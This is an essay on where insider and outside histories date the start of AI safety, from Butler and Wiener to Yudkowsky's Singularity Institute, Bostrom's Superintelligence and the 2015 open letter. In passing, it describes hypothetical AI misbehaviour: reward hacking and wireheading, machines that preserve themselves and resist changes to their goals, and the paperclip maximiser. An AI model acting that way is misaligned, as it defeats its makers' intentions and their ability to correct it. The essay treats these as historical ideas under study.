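# Where AI safety's own histories say the field began, and what the choice of origin does

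## What an origin story is, and where the main insider histories begin

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. It includes alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Much of its literature deals with existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Several people have written histories of the field, and many of them work in it or belong to its community. An insider history is one written by such an author. A history's origin story is its account of when, where and with whom the field began.

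These origin stories differ by a century and a half. *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves's entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a website where safety researchers discuss technical work), begins in 1863 with an essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins its history in 1949 with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley begins its history with its own founding in 2000. *AI Safety and Alignment*, an unsigned essay on a personal website, traces the modern form of the alignment problem to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. These histories disagree partly about facts, but more because "start" can refer to quite different events.

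### People and organizations in the histories

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and warned that machines that could learn might act against their makers' wishes. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, coined "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for a process in which machines design better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, brought Good's idea to more readers with a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity".

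The Extropians were a circle of transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology. Their mailing list, which opened in 1991, brought together many people who later wrote about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who took part in those discussions as a teenager, founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Bostrom, who joined the list in 1995, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Some of the insider histories first appeared on LessWrong, a group blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI.

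### Four meanings of "the start"

The *first statement* is the earliest text that states the idea, so its date depends on which idea one is looking for. Butler suggested in 1863 that machines could replace humans as the dominant form of life. The usual citation for the worry that a machine may carry out a purpose its makers did not really want is a 1960 article by Wiener. The usual citation for the intelligence explosion is Good in 1965, although the science fiction writer John W. Campbell had told a story about a self-improving machine thirty years earlier. Dates can differ even within a single history. pedrochaves credits Butler with the first recorded thoughts on the risk but finds no explicit statement of it before Good in 1970.

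The *first organization* is the earliest body that exists to work on the problem. In 1970, Good proposed an association to discuss the implications of superintelligent machines and the safeguards, and he hoped this discussion would have been thorough by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), wrote in 2012 that no such association appeared until either 1991, with the Extropians' institute, or 2000. The later date is complicated by MIRI's original aim. By its own account, its founders set out to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI and turned most of their research to alignment at some point between 2000 and 2003.

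The *first technical research programme* is the earliest set of problems stated precisely enough for other researchers to take up. One candidate is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001); "Friendly AI" was his early name for advanced AI that reliably acts for humanity's good. Muehlhauser admired the work but complained that Yudkowsky invented his own vocabulary and cited hardly any of the relevant literature, which would have made the work hard for an outsider to build on. Another candidate is MIRI's mathematical research, which became the organisation's main business in 2013. A third is the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says this paper turned the philosophers' concerns into an agenda of five technical problems, among them reward hacking, in which a system scores well on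 its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

The *first recognition* is the point at which researchers outside the original circle begin to treat the subject as a field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates this to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Most histories pick out a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and an open letter of the same year, which called for research on making AI beneficial and which thousands of people eventually signed. An earlier but weaker candidate is a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the discipline's main scientific society, held in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term effects of AI. Its members doubted the more radical forecasts but agreed that more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems would be valuable, which acknowledged a research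 question but fell well short of recognizing a field.

Issa Rice's *Timeline of AI safety*, a long chronological table of texts, organizations and grants, includes a date for each meaning, so differences between authors cannot explain the spread. The field began in 1863 if one means the first statement, since the earliest publication it lists on machines supplanting humans, leaving aside novels and legends, is Butler's essay of June that year. It began in 2000 if one means the first organization, the Singularity Institute, founded on 27 July. It began in 2015 if one means recognition, with the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, and in 2016 if one means a technical programme, with "Concrete Problems", which the Timeline lists as a landmark paper. This puts recognition a year before the programme, which is a little strange. Counting MIRI's work of 2013 as the first programme gives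 the more familiar order, and the evidence here allows either choice.

Some disputes over who came first disappear once it is clear which meaning of "origin" each side is using. MIRI claims to have been the first organization to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem, which is compatible with Wiener having seen the problem in 1949. Other conflicts remain whichever meaning is used. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post that draws its charts from a table of 323 documented events, opens in 2005 with FHI, "the institute where it all began", and dates MIRI's founding to the same year. MIRI and Rice both give 2000. The 2005 date is a mistake, and it hides the fact that the Singularity Institute preceded FHI by five years. The table's coverage also starts in 2005, so the data could not have shown an earlier beginning.

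The starting date also depends on how broadly the field is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception, which covers harmful consequences of AI in general, with a "Catastrophic Conception", which focuses on catastrophic harm from future systems. Wikipedia's article contains both, defining the field broadly and then adding that existential risk is a particular concern. Someone who holds the broad conception can reasonably look for ancestors in safety engineering and the ethics of technology, where *Studying People to Study AI* finds the older roots. For the narrow conception, the natural ancestors are people who wrote about machines taking over. Wikipedia opens its history of AI safety with Wiener in 1949, of AI alignment with Wiener in 1960, and of existential risk from AI with Butler in 1863.

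### Founders, lineages and precursors

A *founder narrative* is an origin story that traces the field's beginning to one person or organization. MIRI's page about itself is an example, and so is the opening of *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, with a different founder.

A *lineage narrative* traces the field back through a line of earlier thinkers. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) contains a recent example. It derives the dominant model of AI safety from the control theory of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), which treats safety as reducing the difference between a system's output and a reference signal. It then extends the line to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the outputs that people prefer. The two procedures are similar, and the comparison is useful for the paper's argument about the limits of judging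 a system by its outputs. But the similarity does not establish that the inventors of the training method owed anything to Wiener.

A *precursor* is an earlier writer who said something similar, whether or not later people learned it from them. Rice's entry for Wiener's 1960 article illustrates how a writer comes to be called one. In 2013 Jonah Sinick pointed out how close the article's arguments were to Yudkowsky's thinking. In 2016 Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited it as a clear statement of an unsolved problem. Both remarks came more than half a century after the article, when the organizations it supposedly anticipated already existed. They are good evidence that Wiener was a precursor, but they don't show what Yudkowsky had read by 2000.

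### Where each history begins

Muehlhauser's 2012 narrative, part of a series titled *AI Risk and Opportunity*, is perhaps the most thorough of the early histories and the source for at least one later one. It begins with Butler and moves through science fiction, Turing, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser starts what he calls the modern era with Vinge, and from there concentrates on Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. He was running the Singularity Institute at the time, and he apologized to readers for covering Yudkowsky in more detail than the other two, explaining that they were colleagues. The account is a lineage narrative up to the 1990s, and then something closer to a founder narrative with three founders, in which Yudkowsky gets most of the space.

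The Alignment Forum entry summarizes Muehlhauser but leaves out Hanson and Bostrom. It instead names Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the prominent writers to come out of the early discussions, and it presents the Singularity Institute as the natural result of Yudkowsky's work. (It also swaps the dates of Vinge's essay and Vinge's novel on the subject.) There is no need to suspect a motive, since shortening a long text is enough to turn a history with several protagonists into one with a single founder.

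*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) divides the past into three eras. The first, which lasts until the turn of the millennium, is mostly speculation. After briefly mentioning Butler, Mary Shelley and Isaac Asimov, the chapter begins this era with Turing's 1950 paper. The second era begins in the 2000s with formal work by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who borrowed tools from decision theory. The third starts shortly after *Superintelligence*, when the field gains talent, money and experiments on real systems. Because the chapter tells a story of growing rigour, it in effect gives the field two beginnings, with Turing starting the ideas and Yudkowsky the discipline. It does not include Wiener in its account of the early ideas.

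Rice goes back furthest, to a version of the legend of the Golem of Chełm, a clay servant that grew out of control, from between 1630 and 1650. Rice tried to include fiction and speculation from before 2000 as comprehensively as possible and was more selective about later material, so the first row shows how far back the search went, and Rice isn't claiming that the field is four centuries old. Rice's summary by period is more informative, with fiction alone until 1950, scientific speculation alongside fiction until 2000, and organizations after that. Butler's essay and a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann fit poorly in the first period, since neither is fiction.

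Roytburg and Miller take the opposite approach and cover the field's origin in one paragraph. They say it began with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that "Concrete Problems" was the next step. They give no founding date or first organization, and they do not mention Turing, Wiener or Good. The paragraph is background to a study of 6,442 conference papers, in which they found that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed inside either AI safety or AI ethics. It is therefore better evidence of what two researchers in 2025 took to be common knowledge about the field than of a considered judgement about Turing.

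| History | Author's position | Starting point | First organization named for the problem | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | Insider; headed the Singularity Institute | Butler, 1863 | Extropy Institute (1991) or Singularity Institute (2000) | Wiener |
| pedrochaves, undated | Insider wiki | Butler, 1863 | Singularity Institute (2000) | Wiener, Bostrom, Hanson |
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | Insiders | Turing, 1950 | Singularity Institute (2000) | Wiener, among the early ideas |
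| Rice's *Timeline of AI safety*, continuing | Close observer | Golem of Chełm, 1630–1650 | Singularity Institute (2000) | The Extropians' list of 1991 |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | Outside the founding circle | Bostrom and Yudkowsky, no date | None | Turing, Wiener, Good |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, 2026 | Insider | FHI, 2005 | FHI (2005) | Everything before 2005 |
| Wikipedia, "AI safety", November 2026 | Open to any editor | Wiener, 1949 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (2015) | Turing, Good, Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute |

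The labels in the second column are rough. Muehlhauser is the clearest insider. Burden held a post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, one of the institutes whose rise such histories record. Rice's timeline follows the community's grants, blog posts and yearly charity reviews in such detail that Rice must at least be close to the community. Roytburg worked in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon and Miller in computer science at Emory, both outside the early institutes, but they wrote for a conference community that wants to bring safety and ethics together.

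### Wikipedia's starting point

Wikipedia's article differs from the other histories in the table. In its text of late November 2026, the historical passage opens with Wiener's 1949 warning that every degree of independence given to a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. It then covers Blay Whitby's 1988 book, which argued for developing AI along ethical and socially responsible lines, and the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. The last two entries in this sequence are the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who introduced the term "AI safety engineering" in 2011, and Bostrom's 2014 book. The passage mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the Singularity Institute. It has no entry between 1988 and 2008, the two decades in which the Extropians' list, the Singularity Institute and FHI all began. The first organization it mentions that is dedicated to the problem is Russell's Center for Human-Compatible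 AI at Berkeley, which Wikipedia dates to 2015 and Rice to 2016.

A May 2023 copy of the article, *AI safety*, already opened its background section with the same quotation from Wiener. The passage also describes events of September 2026 in some detail, so lack of space does not explain the gap. Wikipedia's preference for reliable published sources may partly explain it. The Singularity Institute published little in academic venues during its first decade. Muehlhauser reported that it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had produced from 2001 to 2011. But Wikipedia's biography of Yudkowsky lists AI safety research among the things he is known for, so its editors have evidently found usable sources.

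Wikipedia may not be a neutral outsider among these histories, since insiders helped write its separate article on AI alignment. *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, a LessWrong post by someone who had worked on that article, lists the other contributors, including the safety researcher Richard Ngo and two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The post doesn't say who wrote the history in "AI safety". An author's position is, however, a poor guide to where that author's history will start. The alignment article also now introduces its problem with Wiener, while Roytburg and Miller, who have much less of a stake in the matter, begin with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

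## The view that the field begins with Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

People who start the field with Yudkowsky usually know about Turing, Wiener and Good. They argue that those three saw a danger, wrote a few pages about it and went back to other work, and that a field needs someone who keeps working on the problem. Muehlhauser dates Yudkowsky's full-time research on the risks and opportunities of AI to July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty, and says the Singularity Institute was for many years little more than a vehicle for that research. On this view, nobody before him had worked on the problem full time. The closest thing to the association Good had wanted was the Extropians' institute, whose members also cared about cryonics, mind uploading and much else.

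In this account, the professionals had neglected AI safety. Muehlhauser finds it alarming that early AI scientists took so little interest in it, given that some of them expected to succeed within a few decades. Philosophers and AI researchers began to write about machine ethics in the 1990s, but mostly about whether machines could have moral value and how to make limited ones behave well. They left the question of what a machine far more capable than people would do to futurists on mailing lists. Yudkowsky was one of several such futurists, and he stood out by writing at book length about how to design such a machine to be safe.

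The last argument for this view is that Yudkowsky's writing recruited people. He thought humanity might get only one attempt at superhuman AI, so people would have to correct common errors in their thinking beforehand rather than learn from failures. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, an almost daily series of essays on reasoning, to create a community that could do this. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on Issa Rice's website, dates LessWrong to February 2009 and records that many participants in the institute's visiting fellowships had first heard of the institute there. It also notes that the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in December 2009. The fellowship record is good evidence that the essays brought people to the institute. Finding out how many researchers they brought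 to universities and companies would be harder and would require career histories.

### What the two texts proposed

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is about how to get AI systems to benefit people and not harm them once the systems can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky set no upper limit on their ability. Because a machine might quickly improve itself far past the human level, he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine has limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. That leaves the design of its goals as the safeguard, and most of the text is about what kind of goal system would stay benevolent while the machine rewrote itself.

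Yudkowsky expected programmers to describe their goals poorly, so his answer was a machine that treats the description as an approximation. Burden and colleagues summarize the scheme as a machine that mainly aims to become more friendly and uses Bayesian methods to refine its idea of friendliness from experience. If a programmer tells such a machine that it has misunderstood, it has a reason to accept the correction as evidence about its goal. Yudkowsky hoped that a perfect version would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He discussed a stock objection, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. He replied that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the machine has behaved badly, and that a machine that fully shared this understanding might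 not need elaborate rules.

Muehlhauser lists nine problems that *Creating Friendly AI* engaged with and the machine ethics literature did not. Some concern the situation in which the machine would appear:

- machines that radically improve themselves;
- AI as a threat to human existence;
- a "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time;
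- "selective support", the policy of favouring safer technologies over dangerous ones, which Yudkowsky preferred to regulation or to giving up the research.

Yudkowsky distinguished the content of a machine's goals from how the machine acquires them and from the structure that holds them. He discussed "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward, and "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was meant to serve. He used the term "external reference semantics" for treating the written goal as a possibly mistaken description of something outside the machine. Under "causal validity semantics", the machine examines how it got its goals so that it can discard any that came from a programmer's mistake.

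The list is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky's work was new compared with machine ethics, which dealt with much weaker machines. But that comparison favours him. Muehlhauser also names more than thirty earlier works in AI, philosophy and psychology that Yudkowsky could have cited and didn't. In one of them, from 1982, Good went beyond a passing remark and sketched a machine that would work out a theory of ethics from examples of conduct that people called ethical. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that as far as he could tell there were no major works on the topic to cite. The contrast between his programme and his predecessors' remarks is partly due to how little of the earlier work he had found.

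The endorsements printed at the front of the text should also carry less weight, because the endorsers, though competent to judge it, had ties to Yudkowsky or his institute. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler wrote that it had begun to fill a great blank in the picture of humanity's future. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, where Yudkowsky was a senior associate, and Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007.

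*Creating Friendly AI* had said little about what a friendly machine should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He first divided the work into three problems: keeping a goal stable while the machine modified itself, choosing something good for the machine to do, and finding a kind of goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He thought the last was by far the hardest and gave two examples of failure. A machine that learns to value presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

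The proposal is about how a machine should choose something good to do. Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his volition. He proposed that the machine act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

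He knew that the extrapolation could fail, and named three ways it could become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain both if they got a banana and if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by sixty per cent, so agreement would not be decided by majority vote. It should also take less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. If the results were too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

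Yudkowsky left the central step open, calling the procedure that turns knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition "something complicated". Burden and colleagues point out that he also did not settle how much agreement counts as coherence. They read the proposal as a design philosophy, which seems right. Yudkowsky himself warned that arguing about the machine's final goal was easy, fun and a distraction from the technical work. He may have underestimated some of that work. He described keeping a goal stable through self-modification as relatively straightforward in theory, yet between 2005 and 2007 he and several collaborators were studying the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which makes it hard for a machine to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

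The two texts are strong evidence for an origin in one respect, since several years before Bostrom's institute opened they set out a connected group of problems about the goals of machines more capable than people. They are weaker as a programme that others could join, because almost nothing in them is precise enough to prove or test.

### How Yudkowsky and MIRI word the claim

The earliest claim to priority was about a proposal rather than a field. In the spring of 2001, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, described Friendly AI as "the first specific proposal" for the design of a benevolent AI. By 2013 the claim was about a person. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which MIRI published, has a biographical line that describes Yudkowsky, who had named Friendly AI himself,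 as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement".

MIRI's staff biographies differ more sharply. The newer version of MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment". An older version calls him "a decision theorist" who is widely cited on the long-term future of AI, and doesn't mention founding a field. The older text mentions a 2014 book chapter, so it dates from 2014 or later, and a stored copy is from November 2025. The newer text mentions *TIME* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI, so it dates from 2023 or later, and a stored copy is from August 2026. If both texts were on the same page of the website, MIRI made the change between November 2025 and August 2026. If they were on different pages, both could have been in use since 2023.

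The change suits MIRI's circumstances, though no document explains it. In 2014 MIRI had just turned to mathematical research, and "decision theorist" was a title academics would recognize. In 2023 it turned towards policy and the general public, who may take a founder's warning more seriously than a decision theorist's.

Yudkowsky made the claim most directly in a 2023 TED talk, where he said he had "more or less founded the field two decades ago", when nobody else found the work rewarding enough (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). On X he has introduced himself as the original AI alignment person. His publisher, Hachette Book Group, describes him more cautiously in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the author note for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. The note calls him "one of the founding researchers of the field of AGI [artificial general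 intelligence] alignment".

These versions need different evidence. The claim that Yudkowsky was "one of the founding researchers" allows for several founders, and the texts of 2001 and 2004 are probably enough to support it. The claim that he "founded the field" requires that nobody else had done comparable work and that the later field grew out of Yudkowsky's. The publisher's wording is narrower in another way, because it covers only the alignment of general AI and not the rest of AI safety.

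### Muehlhauser's three figures and their readers

Muehlhauser's narrative of March 2012 did much to present as history the claim that the field began with Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute. After a paragraph on machine ethics, he said he had to cut the review short, and he narrowed a long history to Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, who were all still alive, two of them in their thirties. He apologized for giving Yudkowsky extra space, and used some of it for details that histories of research usually leave out, such as Yudkowsky's childhood score in a talent search and the page of Vinge that led him to choose his life's work.

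Several readers on LessWrong thought this premature. One said they laughed out loud at a main heading that consisted of Yudkowsky's name, and suggested a heading about his ideas instead, because this was exactly why outsiders accused the community of worshipping him. Another compared the tone to a school history textbook and complained that Muehlhauser assessed *Creating Friendly AI* like a teacher discussing George Washington's battle plans. A third made the more substantial objection that Yudkowsky had written no practical AI software, so working developers would see him as bright but full of wrong intuitions about the subject. Another reader joked that seeing his career summarized so plainly had reduced their hero worship by 20 to 40 per cent.

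Muehlhauser seems to have revised the text partly in response to the readers. They quoted him as calling Yudkowsky an "exceptionally bright kid" and the community's decision theory some of the "most advanced" anywhere. The current text has "bright kid" and "most interesting" instead. The headings for Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom are still there.

Most of these complaints were about presentation and don't undermine the facts of the case, but they do point to a weakness in Muehlhauser's selection. He wrote about the people he knew best, at a time when, by his own count, only two major research institutes worked largely on existential risk, and he ran one of them. His narrative is a good source for who published what and when, but a much poorer guide to how much each person mattered, which nobody could have judged well in 2012.

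### The institute's first aim

Muehlhauser also wrote that the conversations of May 2000 that led to the institute were about an organization specializing in AI safety, but the documents of the time describe a different purpose. In January of that year, Yudkowsky (2000) had proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* a "Singularity Institute" to help create an AI that could improve itself until it surpassed human intelligence. He set 2010 as the target date and would have preferred 2005. He was already worried about extinction, but he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to cause it. He saw superhuman AI as the way to get past that danger, so he thought the sooner it came, the better. He expected some of the public to object and wanted supporters to be ready to resist regulation of AI development, or to evade it if it passed.

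The plan makes sense if one assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will also be good. Someone who believes this has little reason to work on a machine's values separately and good reason to build it quickly. Yudkowsky gave up the assumption sometime between 2000 and 2003, when, as the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts it, he realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In September 2000 he declared large parts of the plan obsolete, but that revision concerned how the AI would be built. He now thought a private team could build it without an open-source effort and a new industry behind it.

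The institute's later statements of purpose show how slowly the original aim receded.

| Date | Document | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Founding proposal | Build a self-improving AI by 2010, ahead of dangerous nanotechnology |
| 2000–2006 | Annual tax returns | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| Spring 2001 | Public notice of tax-exempt status | Build the first AI to surpass humans; persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI |
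| May 2004 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | Set a superintelligence in motion before a careless project does |
| May 2007 | Mission statement | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying general AI |
| 2010 | Mission statement | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community and improve humanity's chances of survival |
| 2013 | Mission statement | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact; build it only "as necessary" |

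The word "Friendly" on the Singularity Institute's tax returns does not prove that safety was a concern from the first day, because American charities file these returns after the end of the year they cover, and by then Yudkowsky was already writing *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2001 notice on the Foresight Institute's website is plainer, giving the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans.

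"The turn to safety" therefore covers several changes with different dates. By April 2001, Yudkowsky had concluded that somebody would have to design benevolence into the machine, since that is the subject of *Creating Friendly AI*. He recognized only later that his own earlier work had been dangerous. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates this to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. Burden and colleagues report that he regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete, which appears to include *Creating Friendly AI*, the text on which much of the claim that the field began with him rests.

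The institute took longest to give up its ambition to build the machine, and the evidence from those years is mixed. It made almost none of its technical work from 2005 to 2007 public, in part because its researchers did not want to speed up general AI before safety had made matching progress, a concern that fits a safety organization. Yet in 2008 it helped to found OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build general AI, which remained central to his work at the institute until 2010. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion through research, education and conferences. MIRI's own date for the turn, between 2000 and 2003, fits the change in Yudkowsky's thinking, but a date between 2007 and 2013 is more accurate for the change in the organization's purpose.

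Later accounts play down the founders' plan to build advanced AI themselves, some more than others. Burden and colleagues write that the institute set out to build safe advanced AI and later turned to safety research, though they say it is not clear exactly when. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began funding MIRI in 2016, described the founding mission as helping humanity "prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". This description implies that other people would build such an intelligence, and it omits the founders' aim of building it themselves within ten years.

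Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the institute pursued superhuman AI without a worked-out theory of its safety only briefly. Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the Friendly AI text for comment in April 2001, nine months after the founding. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), followed in May and the full version in June. From then on, building the machine was itself a safety strategy. If the first superintelligence will settle humanity's future, and somebody is going to build it anyway, it matters a great deal that careful people build it first. The institute's programme in 2001 also already included persuading other projects to adopt Friendly AI. And starting with a mistake doesn't disqualify a founder who recognised it himself and then worked on the problem it revealed.

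This reply preserves most of the claim but requires a later date. Nearly every timeline starts AI safety with the organization that Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded in July 2000, but that is a poor starting point because the organization was founded to bring about the event it later tried to make safe. The spring of 2001 is a better one, because from then on at least one person was working full time on how to give a superhuman machine good goals and had produced a long document on the subject. Yudkowsky himself said in the TED talk that he had been working on alignment since 2001.

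## The view that it begins with Bostrom and the academics of 2014 to 2016

People who date the field to the 2010s think a field exists only once researchers outside the original circle recognize it, meaning that they read the work, criticize it and can get posts and grants to continue it. By that standard, Yudkowsky had not started a field in 2001, when he had a problem and a long document about it but hardly any colleagues. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes a similar definition from Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share commitments, methods and funders.

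Academic review matters because outsiders catch mistakes that a small group misses. A referee would probably have told Yudkowsky about some of the earlier work he had overlooked. By this standard, there was not much of a field before 2014, and a small but real one by the end of 2016.

### FHI and the argument of *Superintelligence*

From 2005, a philosopher or mathematician could hold a post at FHI in Oxford and write about superintelligence, because advanced AI was one of several large questions the institute studied. By January 2015, at least seven of its staff, including Bostrom, had job titles that other academics would recognize.

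Bostrom's papers supplied two theses that later writers could cite. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where intelligence means something like skill at prediction and planning. If that is right, nobody can rely on a machine to be good just because it is intelligent, as Yudkowsky did in 2000. The second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, built on a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that goal-seeking systems would tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom generalized this in a 2012 article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, arguing that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, because those help with almost any final goal.

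*Superintelligence* put these pieces into one argument, which Burden and colleagues reconstruct in steps. AI progress will jump at some point and produce a single, generally capable system that pursues goals and can dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal it might have leads to catastrophe because of instrumental convergence, so building it is catastrophic unless the designers are very careful.

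The best-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for only a million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would still leave the machine with a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment, because it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly. Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which the machine does what its makers asked in a way they would hate.

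Because the argument was now set out in steps, critics could dispute a particular premise. This matters for the question of origins because it had been difficult to do with *Creating Friendly AI*. Paul Christiano questioned the jump in progress, and Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services rather than one agent. Ben Garfinkel objected to inferring which design people will choose from what most possible designs are like. He pointed out that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet engineers don't build aeroplanes like that. Burden and colleagues think the case for concern survives these criticisms in a modified form.

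The book also reached readers whom the earlier texts had not. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* for the academic journal *Futures*, which received his manuscript in September 2014, within months of the book's publication. MIRI researchers adopted vocabulary from it almost immediately. John Brockman, the editor of the online magazine Edge, named it as part of what had put the subject "back on the table" when he introduced *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a sceptical talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The magazine's question for 2015 mentioned "Superintelligence" and Bostrom, and nearly 200 public intellectuals answered it, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

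Brockman also called this "hardly new territory" and pointed to warnings by the software engineer Bill Joy in 2000 and the astronomer Martin Rees a few years later. News coverage of remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had prompted Lanier's talk. Bostrom's book was the most thorough treatment in circulation when the press became interested, but it doesn't deserve credit for all of that interest.

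### A letter, grants, posts and experiments

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit recently founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held the Puerto Rico conference, which brought well-known AI researchers together with people from FHI and MIRI. The open letter from the same month had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

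Its first signatories were Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Three founders of DeepMind were among the first eight, and the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed soon after. Bostrom was 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. The editor listed the names in the order people signed. That order may only reflect whom the organizers asked first, but it is still a useful clue to whose names they thought would persuade other computer scientists.

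The letter these people signed was much milder than Bostrom's argument. It recommends research to make capable AI "robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. It also gives a short origin story, in which the only precedent named is the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. The panel's two chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, signed third and fourth. A reader who knew only the letter would conclude that AI researchers had come to the problem on their own.

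The more contentious topics were in an article attached to the letter, with the same title. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) included the possibility of superintelligent machines and of rapid, sustained self-improvement among their examples of worthwhile research. They cited MIRI's research agenda, and Dewey worked at FHI. So the older circle's concerns entered the discipline's literature in 2015, but a signature on the letter is weak evidence that the signer shared them.

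Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015. That July, FLI divided about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy, among 37 research teams. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy. These amounts were small for computer science, but they gave academics with no previous connection to FHI or MIRI a reason to write a proposal on AI safety.

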